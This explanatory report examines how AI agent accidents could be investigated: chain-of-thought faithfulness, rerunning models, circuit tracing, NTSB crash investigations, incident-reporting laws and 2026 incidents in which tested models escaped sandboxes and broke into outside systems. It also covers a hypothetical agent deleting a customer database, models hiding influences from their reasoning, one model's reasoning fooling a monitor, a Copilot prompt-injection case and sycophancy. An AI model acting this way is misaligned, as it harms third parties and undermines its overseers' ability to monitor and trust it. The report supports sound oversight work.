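The chain of thought is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards because the model wrote it before acting. Each new piece of text depends on the text before it, so the chain of thought can influence the action. It can still leave out something that mattered. Researchers measure how often this happens by planting a clue.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a test of whether a model's chain of thought acknowledges what influenced its answer. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a clue that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the clue very probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions it.

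In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the clue in only 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, which produced 10,276 switched answers. The models acknowledged the clue in 69.7 per cent of them, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but only 35.5 per cent when the clue was that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

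These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher measures them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's experiment, almost twice the earlier figure, probably because Young's clues were more explicit, the grading was more generous, and the model may have changed. A second way of grading the same answers raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and one model's rate from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. A lawyer who told a court that a model's working is "75 per cent reliable" would be quoting a figure that could easily change with a different grader.

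Investigators also need the agent's chain of thought, not just its final message. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the clue, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Several leading providers now show users only a summary of the chain of thought, so the firm in Case B may have to get the full text from the provider.

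Agents raise a further problem because much of what they read comes from tools, not the user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models received evidence of the user's politics or other preferences, either in the user's message or in a tool result. For answers that matched the preference, the paper measured how often the model's written reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to it.

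All 15 models stated this less often when the same text came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. The researchers also counted how often, among all answers given after such evidence, a model followed the preference without stating that decision. Every model did this more often with tools, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points. The researchers wrote the tool calls themselves, and slanting an opinion is very different from deleting a database. Still, if a message from the cloud host led the agent in Case B to delete the records, its written reasoning may well not mention the message.

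The hint experiments may well make chains of thought look worse than they are. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short account leaves out most of what a network computes. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other tests. Unfaithful reasoning is also rarer when no hints are planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found rates from 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

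A model also needs no written reasoning to copy a suggested answer, so the hint test covers a case where the model can easily leave out the real influence. On harder problems, the model may need to write out its reasoning to make progress. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examines this by inserting errors into a model's written reasoning and measuring whether the rest of the answer follows them. It finds that the effect depends on the task's difficulty. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports a similar pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

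However, models can do some useful computation that never appears in their written reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models meaningless filler in place of written reasoning, and on one task this raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent. Deleting a customer database over many steps probably takes enough planning to leave traces in the chain of thought. Any factor mentioned there gives an investigator a good lead, but the investigator can't rule out a factor just because it isn't mentioned.

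### Running the episode again

A provider can restore the same model and run it on the same prompt as many times as it likes. The output usually varies because the program picks each piece of text partly at random, so the investigator compares how often the behaviour occurs with and without some element of the prompt. This is an ordinary controlled experiment and does not require understanding how the network works.

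Karvonen and colleagues automated the method. In one investigation, Google's model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code. The function call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 runs the model wrote that it returned 2 to 9. The investigating program then renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does. The mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 runs after the change, which showed that the original names had misled the model.

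In another investigation, which is closer to Case B, a model had invented a file name when it called a tool. The cause was an instruction to respond with "NO other text". When that instruction was removed, the model pointed out that the file was missing. A typical investigation tried 5 to 15 such changes and cost about $1 to $2.

The results can be put in a form that suits a court, which usually wants to know whether something more likely than not made the difference on one occasion. Suppose the behaviour occurs in a proportion $p_1$ of runs with the original prompt and $p_0$ with the element removed. If the reruns reproduce the original conditions, then among the runs in which the behaviour occurred, the share that would not have happened without the element is at least

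$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

For the misread code this is (26 − 1) / 26, or about 96 per cent, although 30 runs leave some uncertainty about both rates. The share exceeds one half whenever the element more than doubles the rate. If the increase is smaller, the element may still have caused the behaviour on the day, but the reruns alone don't show that it probably did.

Rare events are much harder to study. If an agent deletes a database once in 1,000 runs, an investigator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once, and far more to compare two versions of a prompt. Most of the conversations that Karvonen and colleagues studied were short, whereas an agent's run may involve hundreds of steps and several outside services.

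The investigator also needs the exact model version, every instruction the model received, and a safe copy of the systems it was connected to. An imperfect copy may change the result, because models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. Gema and colleagues found such remarks in up to 14 per cent of one model's transcripts, depending on the condition.

Reruns also test only the changes that somebody thinks to try. Karvonen and colleagues found many of their program's written explanations compelling, but warned that these were likely to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they used only the measured results as evidence. They also set aside behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason after trivial rewording, such as changing a character's name from Sarah to Anna. If the deletion in Case B were like that, the investigator could offer no better explanation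 than that small changes in wording affected whether it happened.

### Looking inside the model

Reruns show which inputs mattered but not how the model got from them to the action. Interpretability researchers try to find out by tracing the computation. This is hard because a single neuron, one of the network's basic units, often responds to many unrelated things.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* describes a method in which researchers first train a second network to imitate much of the original model using different units, called features. Only a few features are active at any time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features. Researchers name each feature by reading the passages that activate it.

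They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influenced one another and the next piece of output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), which uses these graphs to check written reasoning, gives the strength of the link from a feature *s* to a later feature or output *t* as

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the first feature is and $w_{s\to t}$ is how strongly it pushes on the second. A feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 therefore contributes 3. The researchers discard the weak links and group similar features together until a person can follow the result.

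For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. One ran through features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. The other ran from features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to one for "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, without any step that resembles carrying the 1.

The graph describes an imitation of the model, so the researchers still have to test it on the original by suppressing or replacing features. They found the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 unexpectedly active when the model was completing the year in a journal citation and predicted 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the model predicted 1998, as expected if the feature was doing the addition.

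The method can also expose a misleading chain of thought. In one test, the model had to compute five times the cosine of a large number, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. In its working, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5. But it didn't show why the model had relied on the suggestion, which an investigator would most want to know.

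In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues informally estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on one model. They wrote that even the successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Research from 2026 suggests that explanations that work when a model succeeds may not work when it fails, which is a further reason for caution in explaining accidents.

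*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers believe perform a particular task. In the main example, GPT-2 small, an old and simple language model, had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The researchers neutralised everything outside the circuit and checked whether the circuit alone gave the same name as the whole model. Four circuits, found in different ways, matched 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the model's correct answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its mistakes.

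Part of the reason could be that mistakes are often close calls, where any small difference can change the answer. But on this task a gap remained when the researchers compared mistakes with equally close correct answers. Adding parts that the original circuit had left out also raised the share of mistakes it reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent. The gap was smaller on some other tasks and disappeared in one case. A circuit that reproduces only the model's successes is of little use to an accident investigator, who is nearly always studying a mistake.

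Karvonen and colleagues tested three newer tools that turn a model's internal activity into words or lists of features. They gave an AI system a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it whether the change would alter the behaviour. Access to the tools did not improve its predictions. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. One tool that describes internal activity in plain language stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that altered the behaviour.

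The same kinds of tools have found odd behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model, perhaps because such behaviours show up as concepts unrelated to the conversation. The test also excluded experiments on the model's internals, since these would have come close to producing the answer directly. The result shows that reading a model's activity adds little to reading the transcript for ordinary behaviour, but it does not show how much an investigator could learn by altering that activity.

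Outsiders can repeat some of this work. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to a case where researchers already knew the answer, and *ADAG* (2026) describes graphs automatically for open models with up to 32 billion weights. *CodeCircuit* (2026) traced a small Google model with only a public software library and a single graphics processor. But it skipped any prompt longer than 550 characters, about a hundred words, and an agent's transcript can be as long as a book. Nobody outside the provider has the weights of a commercial model such as the one behind PocketOS's agent, so PocketOS would depend on the provider, a possible defendant, to do the tracing.

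### What an investigator could swear to

Suppose the transcript in Case B shows that the cloud host warned the agent, just before the deletion, that storage was almost full. In its written reasoning, the agent doesn't mention the warning and only proposes to remove unneeded tables. When the firm asks for an explanation, the agent writes that it panicked and ignored its instructions.

The investigator gets the same model version from the provider and builds a copy of the firm's system with invented customers. In 100 runs with nothing changed, the agent deletes the customer table 62 times. Without the storage warning it does so 4 times in 100, and with an added instruction to ask before deleting anything, once in 100. By the formula above, at least 94 per cent of the deletions in the first set needed the warning. The investigator could then honestly sign a statement like this:

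> At 14:06 the agent ran a command that deleted the customer table, using a password that allowed it to. I repeated the episode 300 times on a copy of the system, with the same version of the model. The agent deleted the table in 62 of 100 runs with nothing changed, in 4 of 100 when I removed the host's storage warning, and in 1 of 100 when I added an instruction to ask first. In my opinion the warning was probably a cause of the deletion, and an instruction to ask first would probably have prevented it. I tested only these two changes, and there may be other causes. I do not know how the model's internal computation led from the warning to the command. I did not rely on the agent's own account.

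The runs are much stronger evidence than the agent's confession because the other side's expert could repeat them and try different changes. The investigator couldn't swear that the agent panicked, that it misunderstood the word "tidy", or that it knew the records were valuable. The chain of thought supports only the narrower claim that the agent wrote about removing unneeded tables before it ran the command.

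If the provider also produced an attribution graph linking the warning to the command, the investigator could treat it as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing the relevant features. If the deletions then stopped, that would be good evidence for it. But if the provider had already retired the model, the investigator would have only the transcript and the logs, and could describe the sequence of events but not test what caused it.

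### Whether machines are easier to review than officials

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI could eventually be easier to review than the officials it replaces. Courts cannot directly check whether an official's stated reason was the real one, so they rely on documents, and experienced officials learn to write documents that survive review. Caputo suggests that interpretability might one day reveal a pattern of activity associated with pretext, or show whether a model actually considered a proposed alternative. In *State Farm*, for example, a court could have looked for signs that the agency had considered requiring airbags alone.

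Caputo calls the technology nascent and its course speculative, and the evidence from 2026 supports that caution. Even a correctly labelled feature can mislead. When Lindsey and colleagues asked their model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature that responds to Texan law and government was active, although the question had nothing to do with law. A judge who heard that a "deception" feature had been active during a benefits decision might give that fact far too much weight.

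Reviewers can already rerun a model on the same case, an advantage over studying human decision-makers that doesn't depend on interpretability. Spamann and Klöhn's experiment couldn't show whether the defendant's irrelevant characteristics had swayed any particular judge, because no judge can decide the same case twice without remembering the first time. If a model had recommended the decision, a reviewer could submit the same file hundreds of times, changing only those characteristics, and learn how much they mattered to that model in that case.

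An official, however, can take responsibility for a reason. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tested this idea by asking Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI companions, then telling it to suppose that studies had contradicted one of its premises. The model described how such evidence would weaken its position, but never plainly withdrew the earlier claim. A single exchange of three prompts is weak evidence about what models can do. But even if a model plainly withdrew the claim, that withdrawal would not bind it in the next conversation, whereas an agency can hold an official to a stated reason in later cases. Reruns can't supply that commitment or show that a factor was lawful or sensible to use.

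The advantage of being able to rerun a model also disappears if nobody keeps the model. If the provider has replaced it and no copy exists, only the transcript remains, if anyone stored it. By contrast, an official who decided a case three years ago may still be available to give evidence, and colleagues and emails may contradict their account.

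## How accidents are reported and investigated

An investigator who can't rerun an event has to reconstruct it from the surviving evidence. Transport safety agencies have done this for decades, often with a wrecked vehicle and no surviving crew. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and some accidents on roads, railways and water. It is independent of the agencies that regulate transport. It can explain what happened and recommend changes, but it cannot fine anyone or order a recall.

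NTSB investigators first secure the evidence, such as the vehicle, its recorders, phone records and witnesses' accounts. Specialist teams write factual reports, which staff use to build a timeline. Investigators then use tests, simulations and calculations to work out what would have prevented the accident or made it less severe. Finally, the board members adopt a report that states the probable cause, lists contributing factors and makes recommendations.

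The companies involved help with much of an NTSB investigation. The agency makes them parties to it so that their engineers can supply and interpret data that outsiders could not read. The companies may also propose a probable cause. Nobody who represents claimants or insurers can take part, so an injured person has no equivalent role.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she was crossing. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but the software was driving. In the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds:

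| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Alternated between those two predictions |
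| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The car hit her at 39 mph. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It either treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along a lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

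Uber also worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator. If the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

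Uber relied on the operator to step in. She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But records showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip and that she had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes. In-car video showed her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds.

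The investigators also found that Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan for its test programme. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It could have used the in-car video to check whether operators were on their phones, but it rarely did. The operator in the crash had completed the route 73 times. The NTSB considered her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop watching a system that nearly always works.

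The NTSB then considered what would have prevented the death. An attentive driver could have seen Herzberg when the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, and stopped in time by braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds. Volvo simulated how its braking system, which had been disabled, would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its revised software, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

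Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors. A British research organisation tested the same model of Volvo on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber had changed several parts of its software at once, so its simulation couldn't show which change mattered.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. As contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which may have been influenced by drugs in her blood. It made nonbinding recommendations that Uber finish setting up a safety management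 system, that Arizona have experts review testing applications before approving them, and that the federal road safety regulator require safety assessments from testers.

The NTSB's report on Herzberg's death does not trace how the software's internal computation classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. The NTSB noted that identifying objects is hard for any such system, and held that Uber should have planned for mistakes. This was enough for investigators who wanted to know what to change. Herzberg might have survived the wrong labels if the software had kept her earlier positions, Volvo's braking had been on, or the operator had been watching. Engineers could correct all of these problems without interpreting a neural network. The method works less well for a refused loan, where the model's output may be the whole decision and there may be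 no other safeguards to examine.

### Keeping the findings out of court

The NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame, though naming an inattentive operator as the probable cause can look very much like blame. US law addresses this in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, which bars any part of an NTSB accident report from being "admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" over the matters the report covers.

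The NTSB's rules, *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014), explain that Congress wanted to keep the agency out of lawsuits and stop it from having too much influence on them. A more general argument for separating safety investigations from blame is that people tell investigators more if their words can't be used against them. The American rule protects candour only partly, because it covers the NTSB's conclusions but not the facts behind them, and courts may admit investigators' factual reports. For the Tempe crash, these include the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, 16 pages on Uber's driving system.

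NTSB investigators can testify about facts they established first-hand if the information is not reasonably available elsewhere, but they cannot offer opinions or appear in court. An earlier edition of the rules, *Testimony of Board Employees* (2011), limits them to testifying once about each accident, normally only after the factual report is public.

A family in the Herzbergs' position could therefore show jurors how the software's labels had changed, but not the NTSB's conclusion that Uber had managed its risks badly. They would have to pay an expert to reach that conclusion without relying on the report. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which the judge struck out the report and the parts of an expert's statement that drew on it.

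The rule can also help the injured side. Uber could not have told jurors that the NTSB had named the operator's phone use as the probable cause, or Herzberg's own conduct as a contributing factor. But Uber settled with her husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. The NTSB adopted its report 20 months later, too late to help them negotiate.

### What Cruise left out

Regulators usually learn about a crash from the company involved. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, requires companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars. In 2023 a company had to report a serious crash within a day and update the report after ten days.

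On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise, outside engineers found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop.

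The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, found that more than 100 employees had been told about the dragging before the company began briefing officials the next day.

Cruise briefed NHTSA by video call that morning. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* says that employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging, and that the part of the video that showed the dragging failed to play. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day. But it left the dragging out of its written report, which had to describe what happened after the crash, and out of the ten-day update. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November.

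California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not told it about the dragging either, and that it had learned of it from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video the department had seen. Cruise employees said they had shown the full video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials without technical problems and had discussed the dragging with them.

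Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had planned to let the "video speak for itself" and had expected regulators to ask questions. The firm blamed poor leadership and a fixation on correcting news reports that Cruise's car had caused the crash. It concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. However, the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and had not interviewed the regulators. In 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

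Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks the terms. It also agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA. The utilities commission fined it another $112,500, according to TTNews' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

The omission made the report false, even though NHTSA had the video showing what was left out. The CJEU similarly held, in a credit scoring case, that a company cannot meet its duty to explain by handing over an algorithm. In both cases, the company has to point out what matters. NHTSA has since extended its deadline for reporting serious crashes to five days, which gives companies more time to get the facts right but means the regulator finds out later.

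### The 2026 Tesla investigation

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on. Tesla's head of AI replied on social media that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down (TTNews, 2026).

The NTSB's preliminary findings, published on 15 July as *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), support parts of both accounts. The driver engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires human supervision, but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

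The headline on *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) went further, stating that a human had been steering. In its preliminary report, the NTSB did not say who or what was steering, why the driver pressed the pedal, or whether the software should have reacted to the end of the road, as the woman's family claims in a lawsuit against Tesla. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. Tesla is a party to the investigation, as Uber was to the Tempe investigation.

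### Duties to report AI incidents

Three recent laws require companies to report serious incidents involving AI outside transport:

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Developer of a frontier model | Developer of a frontier model |
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely the same as California |
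| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Must the company find a cause? | It must investigate | No | No |
| Applies from | August 2026 on paper, but probably December 2027 in practice | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

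Under Article 73, a provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines in the table run from when it learns of the incident, but its first report can be incomplete. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authority, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule could preserve the evidence that an investigator needs to rerun a model. But the provider investigates itself, and the article doesn't specify how thorough the explanation must be.

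Article 73 depends on the same postponed rules as Article 86. It does not cover self-driving cars, which the EU regulates through its vehicle approval laws.

Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice calls for a root cause analysis, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed. Such an analysis is closer to what an investigator in Case B would want, but the code calls for it only after a serious incident.

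The American laws cover frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident report in California must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas NHTSA's order required Cruise to update its reports when it had important new information.

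None of these three laws would cover the deletion in Case B. An agent for tidying databases is unlikely to be a high-risk system, and losing customer records is far below the American thresholds. Case A could fall under Article 73 if the scoring model unlawfully discriminated against an ethnic group, but probably not if it refused one applicant because of a stranger's phone bill.

None of them requires anyone to send the findings to the people harmed, either. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. EU authorities must protect confidential information they receive. An injured person might learn about a report from the news and demand the underlying documents in a lawsuit, but first they would have to know that AI was involved.

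### Proposals for an AI investigation board

In 2017, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a "National Algorithms Safety Board", modelled partly on the NTSB. Such a board could investigate harms involving more than one company, as in Case B, and publish findings that other operators could use. It would need legal powers to obtain transcripts and to stop a provider from retiring the relevant version of a model, because otherwise it would depend on the companies to cooperate voluntarily.

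The United States tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, included officials and industry experts but could not compel anyone to give evidence. In 2024 it reported on an attack in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key but later found no evidence for part of it. The board criticised the company for taking months to correct the explanation.

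The US Cyber Safety Review Board never learned how hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key. It still found their attack preventable, because Microsoft had left the old key working for years and lacked controls that other cloud companies used. A board investigating an AI accident could reach a similar finding even when nobody can explain the model's output, as long as it could compare the company's precautions with those of its competitors. But a board's independence is hard to secure. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all of the review board's members while they were investigating another major attack.

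Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Their job under the Act is to identify and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. The government has been aiming to put the Act fully into effect in 2027.

Legislators who create an AI board would have to decide whether injured people can use its findings. If they copy the whole American rule, claimants could at least use the factual reports, which may be more useful than the conclusions to someone who has no transcript or model to examine. If they also keep the factual reports secret, as California does with incident reports, the investigation might make a similar accident less likely but do nothing else for the people harmed.

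## Investigating harm done by an AI agent

A board investigating AI accidents would need a method for tracing an agent's failure to its causes. In August 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposed one, adapted from the methods aviation investigators use to trace an accident from the last mistake back to the conditions behind it. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each had to investigate their own tests after agents broke into outsiders' systems or tried to deceive people.

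### Three kinds of cause

The framework sorts causes into three groups. System factors are part of the agent and are present in every job it does. They include its training data, the training method, the maker's standing instructions and the program around the model. Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with too much access or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are mistakes visible in the agent's behaviour. An agent may miss information, misunderstand it, choose badly between options or carry out its choice incorrectly. The word "cognitive" only classifies behaviour and does not imply that agents think as people do.

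All three could contribute to the deletion in Case B. The lack of a confirmation step would be a system factor, the powerful password a contextual one, and misreading the customer table as unneeded a cognitive error.

Sorting causes this way only produces hypotheses, and even a developer may be unable to test some of them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o overly flattering. Afterwards OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem.

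Outsiders who have only public information can establish less. Researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's assistant Copilot reveal confidential data. A paper on the flaw concluded from public information that Copilot's filters had stopped neither the email nor the disclosure. That information did not show whether the model had mistaken the email's text for a request from its user, or had identified the commands as malicious and followed them anyway.

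### The evidence in Case B

To test such hypotheses, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. In Case B the list might look like this:

| Evidence | Who holds it | How long it is likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's request and the access it gave the agent | Firm | Until the firm changes its settings |
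| Full transcript, including the chain of thought | Agent's maker and model's provider | Perhaps 30 days, or no time at all under some contracts |
| Maker's standing instructions and program code | Agent's maker | Until the next update, unless the maker archives old versions |
| Exact model version, its settings and a way to run it | Model's provider | Until the provider retires the model |
| The delete command, warnings and error messages | Cloud host | As long as the host's logging settings allow |
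| Instructions for using the host's tools | Cloud host, often in public | Until the host rewrites them |
| Contents of the database before the deletion | Firm and cloud host | Already lost, unless a separate backup survives |

Under its policy as of August 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers had agreements under which it stored nothing. An accidental deletion might not count as a violation, so the firm should assume it has a month at most before the records are deleted.

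*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that companies keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an incident needs investigation. Because complete logs contain personal data, the paper proposes putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the rest for investigators who ask.

Sometimes a company finds that it never made a log it was counting on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled safety filters on work by about 50,000 contractors. It also disabled the logging of suspicious exchanges, so Anthropic could find them later only by reviewing the raw transcripts.

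Public incident databases can't fill such gaps, because they rely on news articles and voluntary reports. A database might record two crashes by the same self-driving car as the same kind of failure, even if one followed unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. Entries also go out of date. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated 1 September, attributes break-ins at three organisations to misconfigured test environments. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and placed much more of the blame on its models.

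Insurers may have more success obtaining records, since they can refuse to pay without them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers build a shared incident database and encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. It also recommends that governments require companies to disclose severe incidents.

### Searching for harm that nobody had reported

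On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. In these tests, a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports a review of 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents, in which Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither it nor the company that built the tests had noticed left them connected.

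That internal review missed a fourth incident, from January. The AI agents Anthropic had used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff found those runs in August while preparing material for an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic reported on 9 September that it then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

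Finding four known incidents is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show how many unknown ones the method would miss. Anthropic also tested automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, and found that they would have missed the most worrying incident. The model had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. A search that relies on one model to read another's reasoning could fail in the same way.

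### Misconfigurations and missed warnings

These investigations are most convincing about the order of events and failures in the arrangements around the models, because computers and staff recorded both at the time. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the exact day of most of the important steps.

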